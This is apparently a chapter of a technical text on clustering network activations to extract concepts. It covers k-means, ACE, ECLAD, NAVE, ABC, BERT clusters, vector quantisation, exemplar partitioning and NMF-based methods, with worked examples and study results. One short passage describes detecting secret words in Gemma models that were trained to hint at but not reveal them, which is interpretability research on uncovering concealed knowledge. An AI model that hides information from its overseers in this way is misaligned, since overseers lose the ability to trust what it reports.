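The usual clustering algorithm is k-means, which divides the activations into k clusters and tries to

minimise Σⱼ Σ ‖z − μⱼ‖².

The outer sum runs over the clusters and the inner sum over the activations z in cluster j. The vector μⱼ is the centroid of cluster j, and ‖z − μⱼ‖² is the squared distance from z to that centroid. The algorithm starts with k initial centroids. It assigns each activation to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments no longer change. Neither step can increase the total.

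Suppose a layer has two neurons. Three striped objects have the activations (4, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 2), and three red ones have (1, 4), (1, 5) and (2, 4). Let k be 2, and let both centroids start badly, on the striped objects at (4, 1) and (5, 1). In the first round, the second centroid gets only (5, 1). The other five activations go to the first centroid, which moves to (2.4, 3.2). Now (4, 1) and (4, 2) are closer to the second centroid, so they switch clusters. The first centroid moves to (1.33, 4.33) and the second to (4.33, 1.33), and the clusters no longer change.

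In each cluster, one activation is at a squared distance of 0.22 from the centroid and the other two are at 0.56, so the total over both clusters is 2.67. The words "striped" and "red" come only from looking at the objects after the calculation.

A new activation of (3, 1) would join the striped cluster. An activation of (4, 4), from something both striped and red, is equally far from both centroids, yet k-means must assign it to one of them. K-means can also get stuck in a poor division, so researchers often run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

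### Choosing the number of clusters

Minimizing the total squared distance can't determine k, because the lowest achievable total falls as k rises. For the six activations, it is 29.67 with one cluster, 2.67 with two, 1.83 with three and 0 with six. The elbow method picks the k after which adding clusters reduces the total only slightly, which here is 2.

Another common guide is the silhouette score. For each activation, let a be the mean distance to the other members of its cluster, and b the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

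(b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette is close to 1 for an activation well inside its cluster, about 0 for one on the border between two clusters, and negative for one that may be in the wrong cluster. Its average over the six activations is 0.73 with two clusters and 0.40 with the best clustering into three, so two is also the better choice by this measure.

The best number of clusters, k, is rarely so clear for real activations. In *Clustering for Explainability* (2024), Lambert, Soni and colleagues clustered the feature maps of single pictures. A feature map is a grid showing where in the picture one channel of the layer responds. They compared the maps first by their whole pattern and then only by the position of the strongest response. As k rose from 3 to 9, the silhouette fell from 0.75 to 0.52 for whole patterns but rose from 0.43 to 0.46 for positions. By this and two other indices,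 the smallest k tested was best for whole patterns and the largest was best for positions. They used 5 and called the choice arbitrary.

The best k also depends on the pictures. In *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) tried 3, 5 and 7 clusters per picture with the same encoder. Five clusters isolated objects best in one collection of photographs, and seven did in another.

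These indices measure how compact and well separated the clusters are, not whether people would regard each cluster as one concept. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean. A user who wants to know whether a network recognises ships by the water around them could merge the three, but someone studying the effect of glare would keep them separate.

In one of Posada-Moreno and colleagues' tests with artificial pictures, the symbols "X", "+" and "*" were grouped together when there were five clusters and separated when there were ten. With fifty, the letter B was split into its centre and its surroundings. Since a person can't easily separate concepts that the algorithm has combined, it is reasonable to start with somewhat too many clusters and merge those that look alike.

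In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) applied k-means with k = 10 to each of 143 image classes and got 1,211 concepts, too many to browse. They then clustered the concepts, so that "snowy background" from huskies could be grouped with the same background from wolves. Their software uses the k with the best silhouette score by default, but it also shows the scores for other values and lets the user choose.

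Density-based algorithms don't require k. They group activations in dense regions of activation space and can leave isolated ones unclustered. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) seeks an algorithm with few parameters, low computational demands and robustness to noise, and notes that the density-based HDBSCAN tunes its parameters automatically. Such methods still need settings that affect how many clusters they find. Ghorbani and colleagues tried an older density-based algorithm and another that sets the number of clusters automatically. The second typically produced 30 to 70 clusters per class, which they then had to merge. They got their best results with k-means.

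### ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues developed Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which finds the concepts in one image class at a time. They applied it to Inception-V3, using 50 images from each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

ACE divides each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The three resolutions are meant to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures. ACE then resizes each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the encoder and clusters the activations using k-means with k = 25.

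K-means assigns every segment to a cluster, however odd the segment is, so ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centroid. It also drops clusters that are rare in the class, such as one made up of many pieces of the same lawn. ACE keeps a cluster if it has segments from more than half of the 50 pictures, more than 50 segments from more than a quarter of the pictures, or more than 100 segments. It then ranks the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores, which use gradients to estimate how often a concept raises the score for the class.

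For police vans, the most important concepts included the tyres and the police logo, while asphalt was unimportant. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and no one had to suspect beforehand that the jerseys mattered. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training pictures for this class and found a jersey in 48 of them.

Thirty people took part in two tests of the clusters. In the first, they saw six images and had to find the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In the second, they chose the more meaningful of two sets, one of four segments from a single cluster and one of four random segments from the same class. They picked the cluster 95.6% of the time. When they described it in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human"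 or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

The clusters looked coherent, but people agreed less about what to call them. Trimming also made the clusters look more coherent. Fifty pictures can yield up to 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps at most 1,000, so these scores describe the typical members of each cluster. Inspecting some of the discarded segments would show a user more of what a cluster contains. Ghorbani and colleagues found some incoherent clusters, but never among the five most important for a class.

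To test whether the concepts mattered to the network, they assigned each segment of 1,000 new pictures to the concept with the most similar examples, then added or deleted the concepts in order of importance. Adding only the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. Deleting them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. They also added and deleted concepts in random and reverse order, which controls for the number of concepts but not for their area. Deleting a concept that covers half the picture may lower accuracy just because of its size.

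They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, and more than 40% correctly for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time. So for some classes, the network can usually recognize the class from these pieces even when they are arranged randomly.

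### What cropping and resizing do to a segment

Segments have irregular outlines, but most image networks are built for images of one size. ACE fills the area around a segment with grey and stretches the result to fit, ignoring its proportions. Stretching a segment 40 pixels wide and 160 high into a square widens everything in it fourfold relative to its height, so a stripe that rose at 45 degrees rises at about 14 degrees afterward.

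The activation therefore reflects the segment's shape as well as its content. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues warn in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (2026) that tall and wide pictures of the same concept can end up in different clusters. The grey filling could also put unrelated segments with similar outlines in the same cluster. Cropping removes context too, so a wheel cut from a car may have a different activation from the same wheel on the car.

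How much this matters depends on the encoder. ACE grouped two car windows together although one was twice as large as the other, and Ghorbani and colleagues say that the method works best with networks that tolerate changes of scale and proportion. Boubekki and colleagues compared CONE-SHAP, a related method based on segments, with other methods by training a separate classifier to recognise handwritten digits from the extracted concepts. The classifier was 10% accurate with CONE-SHAP, no better than guessing, and about 99% accurate with the other methods. They suggest that CONE-SHAP did badly because the cut-out segments were too unlike the encoder's training pictures.

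### ECLAD

ECLAD avoids cropping by giving every pixel its own vector. It runs the whole picture through the network, takes the activations of four layers, interpolates each layer's grid up to the size of the picture, and joins the four vectors at each pixel. With the small network ResNet-18, whose four layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, each pixel's vector has 960 numbers.

A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 activation vectors, one per pixel, so a whole dataset has far too many to cluster at once. ECLAD therefore uses a version of k-means that updates the centroids using two pictures at a time. To locate the concepts in a new picture, it assigns each pixel to the nearest centroid. At the clustering stage, ECLAD runs the network once per picture, while ACE runs it on up to 145 segments per picture.

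Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested the method on artificial pictures in which they knew the exact location of every element. In one dataset, each picture contained an A or a B, which determined its class, and an irrelevant "+". In the example they examined, ECLAD found separate clusters for all three. ACE found the B and the "+" but not the A, and several of its clusters consisted of background patches.

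However, across five network designs and 20 seeds, ECLAD's clusters matched the locations of the relevant elements only about as well as ACE's. ACE did better when the elements had clear outlines, and ECLAD did better when they didn't, as with the stroke that turns a C into an O. ECLAD had a clearer advantage in ranking the concepts by importance, which it does using the gradients at each cluster's pixels.

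On photographs of metal castings, one of ECLAD's ten clusters covered pinholes, scratches and deformed edges, another covered well-formed inner edges, and a third covered the background. An engineer could use these clusters to check whether the network relies on the defects. Their boundaries are less exact than they look on a pixel-by-pixel map, because the network's last layer may have a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, and interpolation adds no detail.

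### NAVE

Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations (NAVE), a method by Boubekki and colleagues, also clusters joined vectors from several layers of a frozen encoder. Before joining the vectors, NAVE divides each one by its length and scales it according to the number of channels. The method also works with vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Boubekki and colleagues recommend using only the last layer for vision transformers and the last two blocks of layers for the larger ResNets.

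The clusters depend only on the encoder, so retraining the final classifier doesn't change them. To keep a cluster's meaning consistent across pictures, Boubekki and colleagues suggest fitting k-means separately to many pictures from each class, then pooling the centroids. Ten classes with 20 clusters each give 200 centroids. A user can interpret a centroid by looking at the training patches closest to it.

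To measure whether the clusters match objects, they divided each photograph into five clusters and compared the regions with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. They counted a success if the overlap between a region's box and a drawn box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. The table gives the success rates on VOC07, a standard collection of photographs. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, and ViT-B is a larger one.

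| Source of the regions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ViT-S trained on ImageNet | 68.7% |
| ViT-S trained on chest X-rays | 42.8% |
| ViT-S with random, untrained weights | 45.2% |
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet | 44.1% |
| SLIC, without any network | 43.1% |

Boubekki and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are too high, because they chose the region that best fitted the drawn box. The right comparison is therefore the untrained network, which scores 45.2% from colour, position and the generous scoring alone. Training on ImageNet adds about 23 points. Boubekki and colleagues suspect that ViT-B did badly because it divides objects into smaller parts, although it still scored only 49.6% with three clusters. The normalisation and scaling hardly mattered here. With a different encoder and three blocks of layers, the success rate was 60.5% with both and 59.7% with neither.

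NAVE can also reveal a misleading cue. Boubekki and colleagues added a small black box to every healthy chest X-ray, then trained a network to detect pneumonia. In the two test pictures they show, one cluster covered an area much larger than the box, while the clusters for the lungs stayed largely intact. The anomaly is visible without knowing the network's prediction, though two pictures are only an illustration.

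### Activation-Based Concepts

SLIC draws boundaries based on the colours in a picture, regardless of whether the network responds to the regions inside them. Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), the method of Bianchi and colleagues, bases the boundaries on activations. For each picture, it groups similar feature maps from the last convolutional layer and averages each group, which leaves three to eight maps. It then runs SLIC on these maps instead of on the picture. It selects one segment from each map, favouring segments that contain much of the map's most active 5% and little else, and crops the rectangle around that segment from the original picture.

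ABC's rectangles need no grey filling. They also need no stretching, because ABC uses a version of the network that accepts pictures of any size and then averages the activations over all positions. This removes two of the distortions in ACE, though a cropped patch still lacks its context.

For the final step, ABC replaces k-means with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each patch as a sum of concept directions with weights of zero or more. It tries between 7 and 20 directions and keeps the number for which the 50 most typical patches of each concept are most alike on average. It then drops concepts whose patches have an average cosine similarity below 0.5 and merges those whose directions have a similarity above 0.85. This left 4 to 12 concepts per class. Bianchi and colleagues set these thresholds by looking at the results, so the choice of k still depends on human judgement.

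In a user study, 216 people, mostly university students, saw an example image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. Each person answered 20 questions about ABC's concepts and 20 about those from CRAFT, an earlier method that crops square patches at random. The average scores were 94.9% for ABC and 69.3% for CRAFT. Experience in machine learning made no significant difference.

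The study compares the complete methods, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from cropping along the activations. CRAFT used its default of ten concepts per class, some of which overlapped, and questions are hard to answer when two groups show nearly the same thing. ABC had already merged its most similar concepts, so merging CRAFT's in the same way would test the cropping more fairly.

Bianchi and colleagues also blanked out the regions of 5,000 pictures where each concept was strongest, starting with the most important concept. The network's score for the correct class fell with both methods, and the first concept caused the largest drop. That drop was larger for ABC, but otherwise the methods performed similarly. ABC's concepts were much easier for people to recognise, but this test gives little reason to think that they describe the network's decisions much better than CRAFT's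 do.

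## Clustering word and token representations in language models

Clustering also works on text, using the activations of tokens instead of image patches. A language model first gives each token a fixed vector, so the word "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, apart from its position. Each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding words. After a few layers, "bank" has one activation in "the bank raised its rates" and another in "the bank of the river".

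Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's activations vary with context in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In every layer, a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of this variation, on average. Two uses of the same word still had more similar activations than two different words, but uses of the same word were much less alike in the upper layers.

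Clusters of activations group uses of words, and two uses can be close because they share a sense, a grammatical role or a topic. All three help a network predict other words. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, then clustered its activations. The clusters separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and verbs that need an object from verbs that don't, although Elman hadn't given the network these categories.

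### Merging clusters step by step

Elman used hierarchical clustering. Its agglomerative form starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Under Ward's criterion, it always chooses the merger that least increases the total squared distance between activations and their centroids. If clusters A and B have n_A and n_B members and centroids μ_A and μ_B, merging them increases the total by

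[n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)] ‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

For the three striped and three red objects in the k-means example, the first four merges add 0.5 or 0.83 each. The fifth joins the striped objects to the red ones and adds 27. Stopping before the fifth merge gives the same two clusters as k-means.

The mergers form a tree that shows which clusters are closely related, and the result doesn't depend on random starting points. But the method needs the distance between every pair of activations, so doubling the number of activations quadruples the memory required.

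### A thousand clusters from BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied Ward's method to each layer of a 12-layer BERT model. They started with 250,000 news sentences (about 5 million tokens) but kept only about 210,000 tokens, because clustering even 200,000 activations takes about 400 GB of memory. They dropped grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred once, and words that occurred more than ten times.

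The elbow method and the silhouette score gave unreliable results, so Dalvi and colleagues chose the number of clusters by trial. They settled on K = 1,000 per layer to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words.

Three annotators then examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87%) to be meaningful. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also examined 187 pairs of sibling clusters in the tree and found that 142 (76%) formed a meaningful larger group.

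A cluster counted as "meaningful" if its words shared a meaning, a grammatical form, a position in the sentence or just some letters. The 87% is therefore the share of clusters in which people could find some pattern, which may not be the pattern that BERT uses. Still, some of the distinctions were fine-grained. For example, two sibling clusters separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for amounts of money. Another cluster grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "Maid" and "housekeeper", even in sentences that didn't indicate anyone's sex, which suggests that BERT had learned a stereotype.

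Far fewer clusters matched established linguistic categories. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens belonged to one category. Of the 1,000 clusters, 30% matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, while no other set of categories matched more than 10%. When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad ones, the share matching a part of speech rose to 50%. Many of the remaining clusters were meaningful but combined tokens from different categories. For example, one contained both singular and plural nouns for foods and plants.

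The clusters also changed with depth. In the embedding layer, before any context is mixed in, many clusters contained words that shared a sequence of letters. Clusters that matched grammatical categories were most common in the middle and upper layers. The lowest layers are therefore poorly suited to studying grammar or context.

### Using a cluster to explain one prediction

To use these clusters on new text, a researcher has to decide which cluster each new activation belongs to. Dalvi and colleagues tried assigning each activation to the cluster with the nearest centroid, but this was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. An activation at the end of a long, thin cluster may be closer to the centroid of a neighbouring cluster than to its own. A classifier trained on the clusters' members worked better.

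Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, built an explanation method called LACOAT on this idea. They clustered the activations of the words in a model's training data. For a new input, LACOAT uses integrated gradients, a method for scoring each token's contribution to the output, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total. A logistic regression classifier then assigns each of these tokens to a cluster. It has weights w_j and an offset b_j for each cluster j, and chooses the cluster with the highest value of

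w_j · z + b_j.

The user sees the other members of that cluster. If the word is "trump", for example, the other members might be verbs, surnames or names of towers, which shows which sense of the word the model has encoded. ChatGPT also writes a short summary of what the members have in common with the input.

Many text classifiers add a classification token to each input and base their prediction on that token's last-layer activation. In that layer, the explanation of a film review's classification is usually a group of similar training reviews. For one negative review that BERT classified as positive, the group contained both praise and criticism, a sign that the prediction was doubtful. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" in the review corrected the prediction, and the new group contained only negative reviews.

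In a test with four annotators and 50 predictions, the cluster helped people understand the prediction in 44 cases, while ChatGPT's summary helped in only 17. The classifier is also less reliable in the layer where the explanations are most useful. On film reviews, it assigned held-out BERT activations to the correct cluster 100% of the time in layer 2 but only 68% of the time in layer 12. The correct cluster was among its first five choices 94% of the time.

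To test whether the clusters affect predictions, Yu and colleagues subtracted the chosen cluster's centroid from the classification token's activation. In RoBERTa, this changed 44% of the predictions about film reviews and 46% of those about toxic comments, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed about 0.1%. But 95% of RoBERTa's last-layer clusters for film reviews came almost entirely from reviews of one class, so subtracting the centroid of a "positive" cluster probably removes positivity in general, whatever else its members share. The centroid of a different positive cluster would be a more informative comparison than a random vector.

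### Learning a codebook

Vector quantisation also assigns each activation to one of K vectors, which form a codebook, but it learns the codebook together with a small network. The network adjusts an activation, replaces it with the nearest codebook entry and learns to reconstruct the original activation from that entry alone. Good reconstruction requires entries that preserve as much as possible of the differences between activations.

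In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) presented CLVQ-VAE, which uses the entries for one layer to predict the activations of a later one, such as layer 12 from layer 8. Each layer of a language model adds to a running total, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. The researchers hoped that their method would merge this duplicated information into a single entry.

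The method first changes each activation z slightly, to

z′ = (1 − α) z + α LN(Wz + b),

where W, b and α are learned, α is at most 0.5, and LN rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. During training, CLVQ-VAE finds the five codebook entries nearest to z′ and picks one at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−d), where d is the squared distance. If only three entries were available, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, their probabilities would be 71%, 26% and 4%. This randomness helps to keep more of the codebook in use.

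A decoder then predicts the later layer's activations ŷ from the chosen entries e. Training minimises

Σ [‖y − ŷ‖² + 0.1 ‖z′ − e‖²],

where y is the true later activation. The second term keeps z′ close to its entry. The entries themselves follow a moving average of the vectors assigned to them, much as centroids do in k-means.

The decoder can also use the original activations from the earlier layer. Garg and colleagues included this path so that the codebook could leave out low-level detail. As with the residual paths around concept bottlenecks, the prediction may therefore depend on information that no codebook entry contains.

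They used 400 entries and tested them by removing one entry's direction from the activation that represents a whole text. If that activation is x, the result is

x − [(x · e) / (e · e)] e.

For x = (3, 1) and e = (1, 1), this gives (1, −1), which is at right angles to e. The removed entry was the one assigned to the text's most influential token. A separate classifier, trained on the unmodified activations, then predicted the text's class. The table shows its accuracy after different removals.

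| Model and task | Nothing removed | Random direction | Another entry in use | The token's own entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, film reviews | 87.3% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, news topics | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |

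The token's own entry usually mattered most, which is better evidence than a comparison with random directions alone. In the most dramatic result, removing the entry left the classifier with an accuracy of 5.9% on film reviews, where guessing would get about half right. Reversing the classifier's answers would give an accuracy of 94%, so the removal pushed the reviews to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary without erasing the information about their class. WebWire's press release *Facilitating Audits of Language Models* describes the result as a 93% drop in the model's accuracy, but Garg and colleagues measured only the separate classifier.

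CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in accuracy in five of the 12 combinations of model and task, hierarchical clustering in three, and a version of CLVQ-VAE that reconstructed the same layer in two. Predicting a later layer instead made almost no difference for RoBERTa on film reviews, where the same-layer version reduced accuracy to 6.3%. It made a large difference for RoBERTa on toxic comments, where accuracy was 61% with the cross-layer version and 90% with the same-layer one.

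Fourteen people also looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews and guessed, without seeing the reviews, whether the model had classified each as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with hierarchical clustering. The difference is large but comes from few reviews, and it partly reflects how closely CLVQ-VAE's entries follow the class. The word "entertainment" was assigned to one entry in a positive review and another in a negative one, and at least 90% of each entry's tokens came from reviews of the matching class.

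Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, tested a simpler version that reconstructs a single layer. On 500,000 activations, this version took about 9 minutes and used 2.5 GB of memory, while k-means took 7 minutes and used 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets. In six of the nine main comparisons, removing the assigned concept changed the model's confidence most when vector quantisation had produced the concepts, though often by a small margin. K-means is therefore a reasonable first choice, particularly since versions that process the data in small batches, like the one in ECLAD, also avoid the growth in memory use.

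### Splitting clusters in Qwen

In 2026, a researcher used k-means on a much larger set of activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The set contained nearly 25 million activations from 50,000 documents, and the researcher fit the clusters on a random sample of one million activations. After subtracting the mean activation and scaling every vector to length 1, the researcher divided the vectors into 64 clusters, then did five rounds of splitting every cluster in two, which produced 2,048 clusters.

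Some splits made sense, such as those of a noun cluster, which divided into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, groups and concepts. Others did not, such as the first split of a verb cluster, which left "is", "was" and "are" on both sides. Unlike Dalvi and colleagues' clusters, these included common words such as "in", which had separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence.

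To measure how coherent the clusters were, the researcher showed a language model acting as judge two sets of 20 text snippets, each with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. The judge identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and was nearly as accurate with 64 clusters as with 2,048. For the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same layer, it was right about 79% of the time.

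The way the researcher chose the snippets favours the clusters. Each cluster's snippets were the 20 closest to its centroid. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidates, so the judge saw the best 0.01%. Even with 2,048 clusters, the judge saw the best 0.4%. The SAE had 65,536 units with only about 39 candidates each, so the judge saw about half of each unit's candidates, including many weak examples. A fairer test would draw the snippets from the same share of candidates for both methods. It should also check how often the judge can answer from the marked word alone, since 20 snippets that all mark "in" are easy to recognise as a set.

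The researcher also replaced the activation of a prompt's last token with one in the direction of a cluster's centroid. Given a program ending in "import java", Qwen normally continued with the name of a Java library. With the centroid of a cluster for the token "org", it continued with a library whose name begins with "org". When the researcher replaced the activation of "was" using the centroid of a cluster for full stops, Qwen started a new sentence. These examples show that a centroid can substitute for a real activation. But both clusters consist mainly of one token, so the replacement may do little more than swap one token for another.

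### Exemplar partitioning

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) defines each region by a real activation, called an exemplar, instead of a centroid. The method processes activations one at a time, after subtracting an average and scaling them to length 1. If a new activation is close enough to an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest one's region. Otherwise it becomes the fixed exemplar of a new region. When Rumbelow used running means instead of fixed exemplars, a few regions often grew to include most of the data.

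The user sets the distance threshold, and the number of regions then depends on the data. The process stops when a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new exemplar. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a strict threshold gave 20,295 regions and a loose one gave 203.

The result depends on the order of the data. Suppose three activations point at 0, 20 and 50 degrees, and the threshold is 35 degrees. If they arrive in that order, the first becomes an exemplar, the second joins it, and the third is too far from it and starts a new region. If the one at 20 degrees arrives first, both others join it and there is only one region.

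Rumbelow found that a region is more likely to reappear under a different order if it has many members that point in similar directions. The score

D = log₁₀(n c²)

combines the number of members n with the length c of their average, which is 1 if they all point the same way. Between runs with different orders, the means of matched regions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest scores, and 0.59 to 0.62 for the fifth with the lowest. A user can therefore discard the least reliable regions after a single run.

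Rumbelow tested the regions on 500 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting whether a text contains a given concept. For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to select the best region. The score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above one without it. Exemplar partitioning scored 0.937, compared with 0.911 for an SAE whose units were selected in the same way and 0.946 for directions fitted to the labelled texts. It also used about a thousandth as much data as the SAE. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.931, so the benchmark requires little understanding of context. The test also ranked texts by their similarity to a region's mean, which uses the region as a direction and ignores its boundary.

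In another experiment, Rumbelow looked for secrets in 21 versions of a Gemma model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. She kept only the regions that the original model's activations never entered, and found the vocabulary items closest to each region's mean. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one region had the secret word among its four closest items. But each model had several candidate regions, and Rumbelow picked the best one knowing the answer. A rule that considered only the two regions with the most new activations found the word in 13 models.

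Assigning each token to one region discards some information. With 203 regions, a classifier given only how often a text's tokens fell into each region reached 82% of the accuracy of a classifier given the full activations. With 20,295 regions, it reached 90.5%.

Dividing activations into more regions does not separate concepts that occur together, as Rumbelow showed with prompts such as "40 (blue) red". With a loose threshold, the last token's activations formed three regions, one for each final colour, while a stricter threshold gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. When yellow appeared only in brackets, it never got its own region, and the red and blue regions were instead split by whether the bracketed colour was yellow.

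## Separating several concepts in one activation

Concepts that occur together are also a problem in the k-means example with six activations. A seventh object that is both striped and red, with the activation (4, 4), lies far from both centroids, at a squared distance of 7.22 from each. K-means has to assign it to one cluster arbitrarily, and the object then stays there because that cluster's centroid moves toward it. For example, if the object joins the striped cluster, that centroid moves to (4.25, 2), which is closer to the object than the red centroid is. Counting the red objects by cluster would then miss this one.

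A weighted sum of the original centroids describes the object exactly, apart from rounding:

0.71 × (4.33, 1.33) + 0.71 × (1.33, 4.33) = (4, 4).

The activation (3, 1), which k-means put in the striped cluster, is 0.69 times the striped centroid plus 0.02 times the red one. A separate cluster for striped red objects would also solve the problem here, but ten properties that can each be present or absent would need a cluster for each of their 1,024 combinations, while a weighted sum needs only ten directions.

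For an activation (x, y), the weight of "striped" is 0.255x − 0.078y. The negative term corrects for red objects, which also activate the first neuron a little. The weight therefore differs from similarity to the striped centroid, since red objects are somewhat similar to that centroid. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls a vector like (4.33, 1.33) an encoding direction, because adding it to the activation makes the object more striped. It calls a vector like (0.255, −0.078) a decoding direction, because its dot product with the activation gives the weight. A concept activation vector is an approximate decoding direction, so it is better for detecting a concept than for changing it.

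### One formula and four constraints

Suppose a table A has one row per activation. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several extraction methods approximate A by the product of two tables:

minimise ‖A − UV‖² over U and V.

Each row of V is the direction of one concept unit, and each row of U holds one input's weights for those units. The methods differ in which values they allow. The last two columns give results for the final layer of ResNet-50, an image network, averaged over ten classes. The error is relative to the size of the activations.

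| Method | Weights (U) | Directions (V) | Error | Weights equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | a single 1, the rest 0 | any | 0.66 | 95% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | any | at right angles | 0.54 | 0% |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | zero or more | zero or more | 0.57 | 44% |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | computed by a network, mostly 0 | any | – | – |

K-means has high error because it can't represent an activation as a combination of concepts. Its advantage is that it replaces each activation with the mean of real ones, so the result stays close to the data.

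PCA has the lowest possible error for a given number of units, but its units are often hard to name. In the example with seven objects, its directions are (0.71, −0.71), or "striped rather than red", and (0.71, 0.71), or "striped or red". The striped red object scores zero on "striped rather than red", just like an object that is neither. PCA can't find the two centroids, because its directions must be perpendicular and the centroids are only 56 degrees apart. It can also miss a concept that hardly varies. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog.

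In NMF, units can only add to one another, so one unit can't offset an error in another. This favours units that stand for parts, such as an ear or a wheel. NMF's error was only slightly higher than PCA's, and its directions were much more similar across different subsets of the data than PCA's were.

The constraints don't always determine the units. NMF can reproduce all seven activations exactly using either the directions (5, 1) and (1, 5) or the neurons' own axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat this as a general problem in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, since different sets of concepts can explain the same activations equally well. A low error therefore doesn't prove that a method has found the network's own concepts.

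### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which Bianchi and colleagues compared with ABC, uses NMF to find the concepts in one image class. It starts with all the pictures that the network assigns to the class, including the ones it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It cuts the pictures into random crops and enlarges them to the network's input size. It then averages each crop's activation over all positions, so grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as the same concept.

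CRAFT then alternates between improving U with V fixed and improving V with U fixed. This reaches a local minimum of the error, which may not be the lowest one. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps V fixed and searches for the best non-negative weights. With the directions (5, 1) and (1, 5), an exact match for the activation (6, 0) would be 1.25 of the first direction minus 0.25 of the second. Because weights can't be negative, CRAFT uses 1.15 of the first direction alone, which leaves some error. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that every new input requires its own optimisation, which is slower than applying a decoding direction.

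Some units mix several concepts. The last layers of a classifier give images of the same class similar activations, which can merge concepts that earlier layers keep separate. When a unit is unclear, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weights for it, computes their activations at an earlier layer and runs NMF again. The new units are sub-concepts of the original unit.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested this splitting on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. Each participant saw five crops from one class and looked for the one that showed a different concept. Experts found it 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that chance could explain. The others found it 61% and 67% of the time. In another test, both groups chose the sub-concept over the broader concept as the better fit for a crop about 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence than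 it looks, because a narrower group of crops usually resembles each of its members more closely.

They also tested whether the concepts help people predict a network's outputs. Participants studied pictures with the network's outputs and an explanation, then predicted its outputs for new pictures. The scores below are their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no explanation.

| Pictures | CRAFT | ACE | Best heatmap method |
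|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, biased network | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
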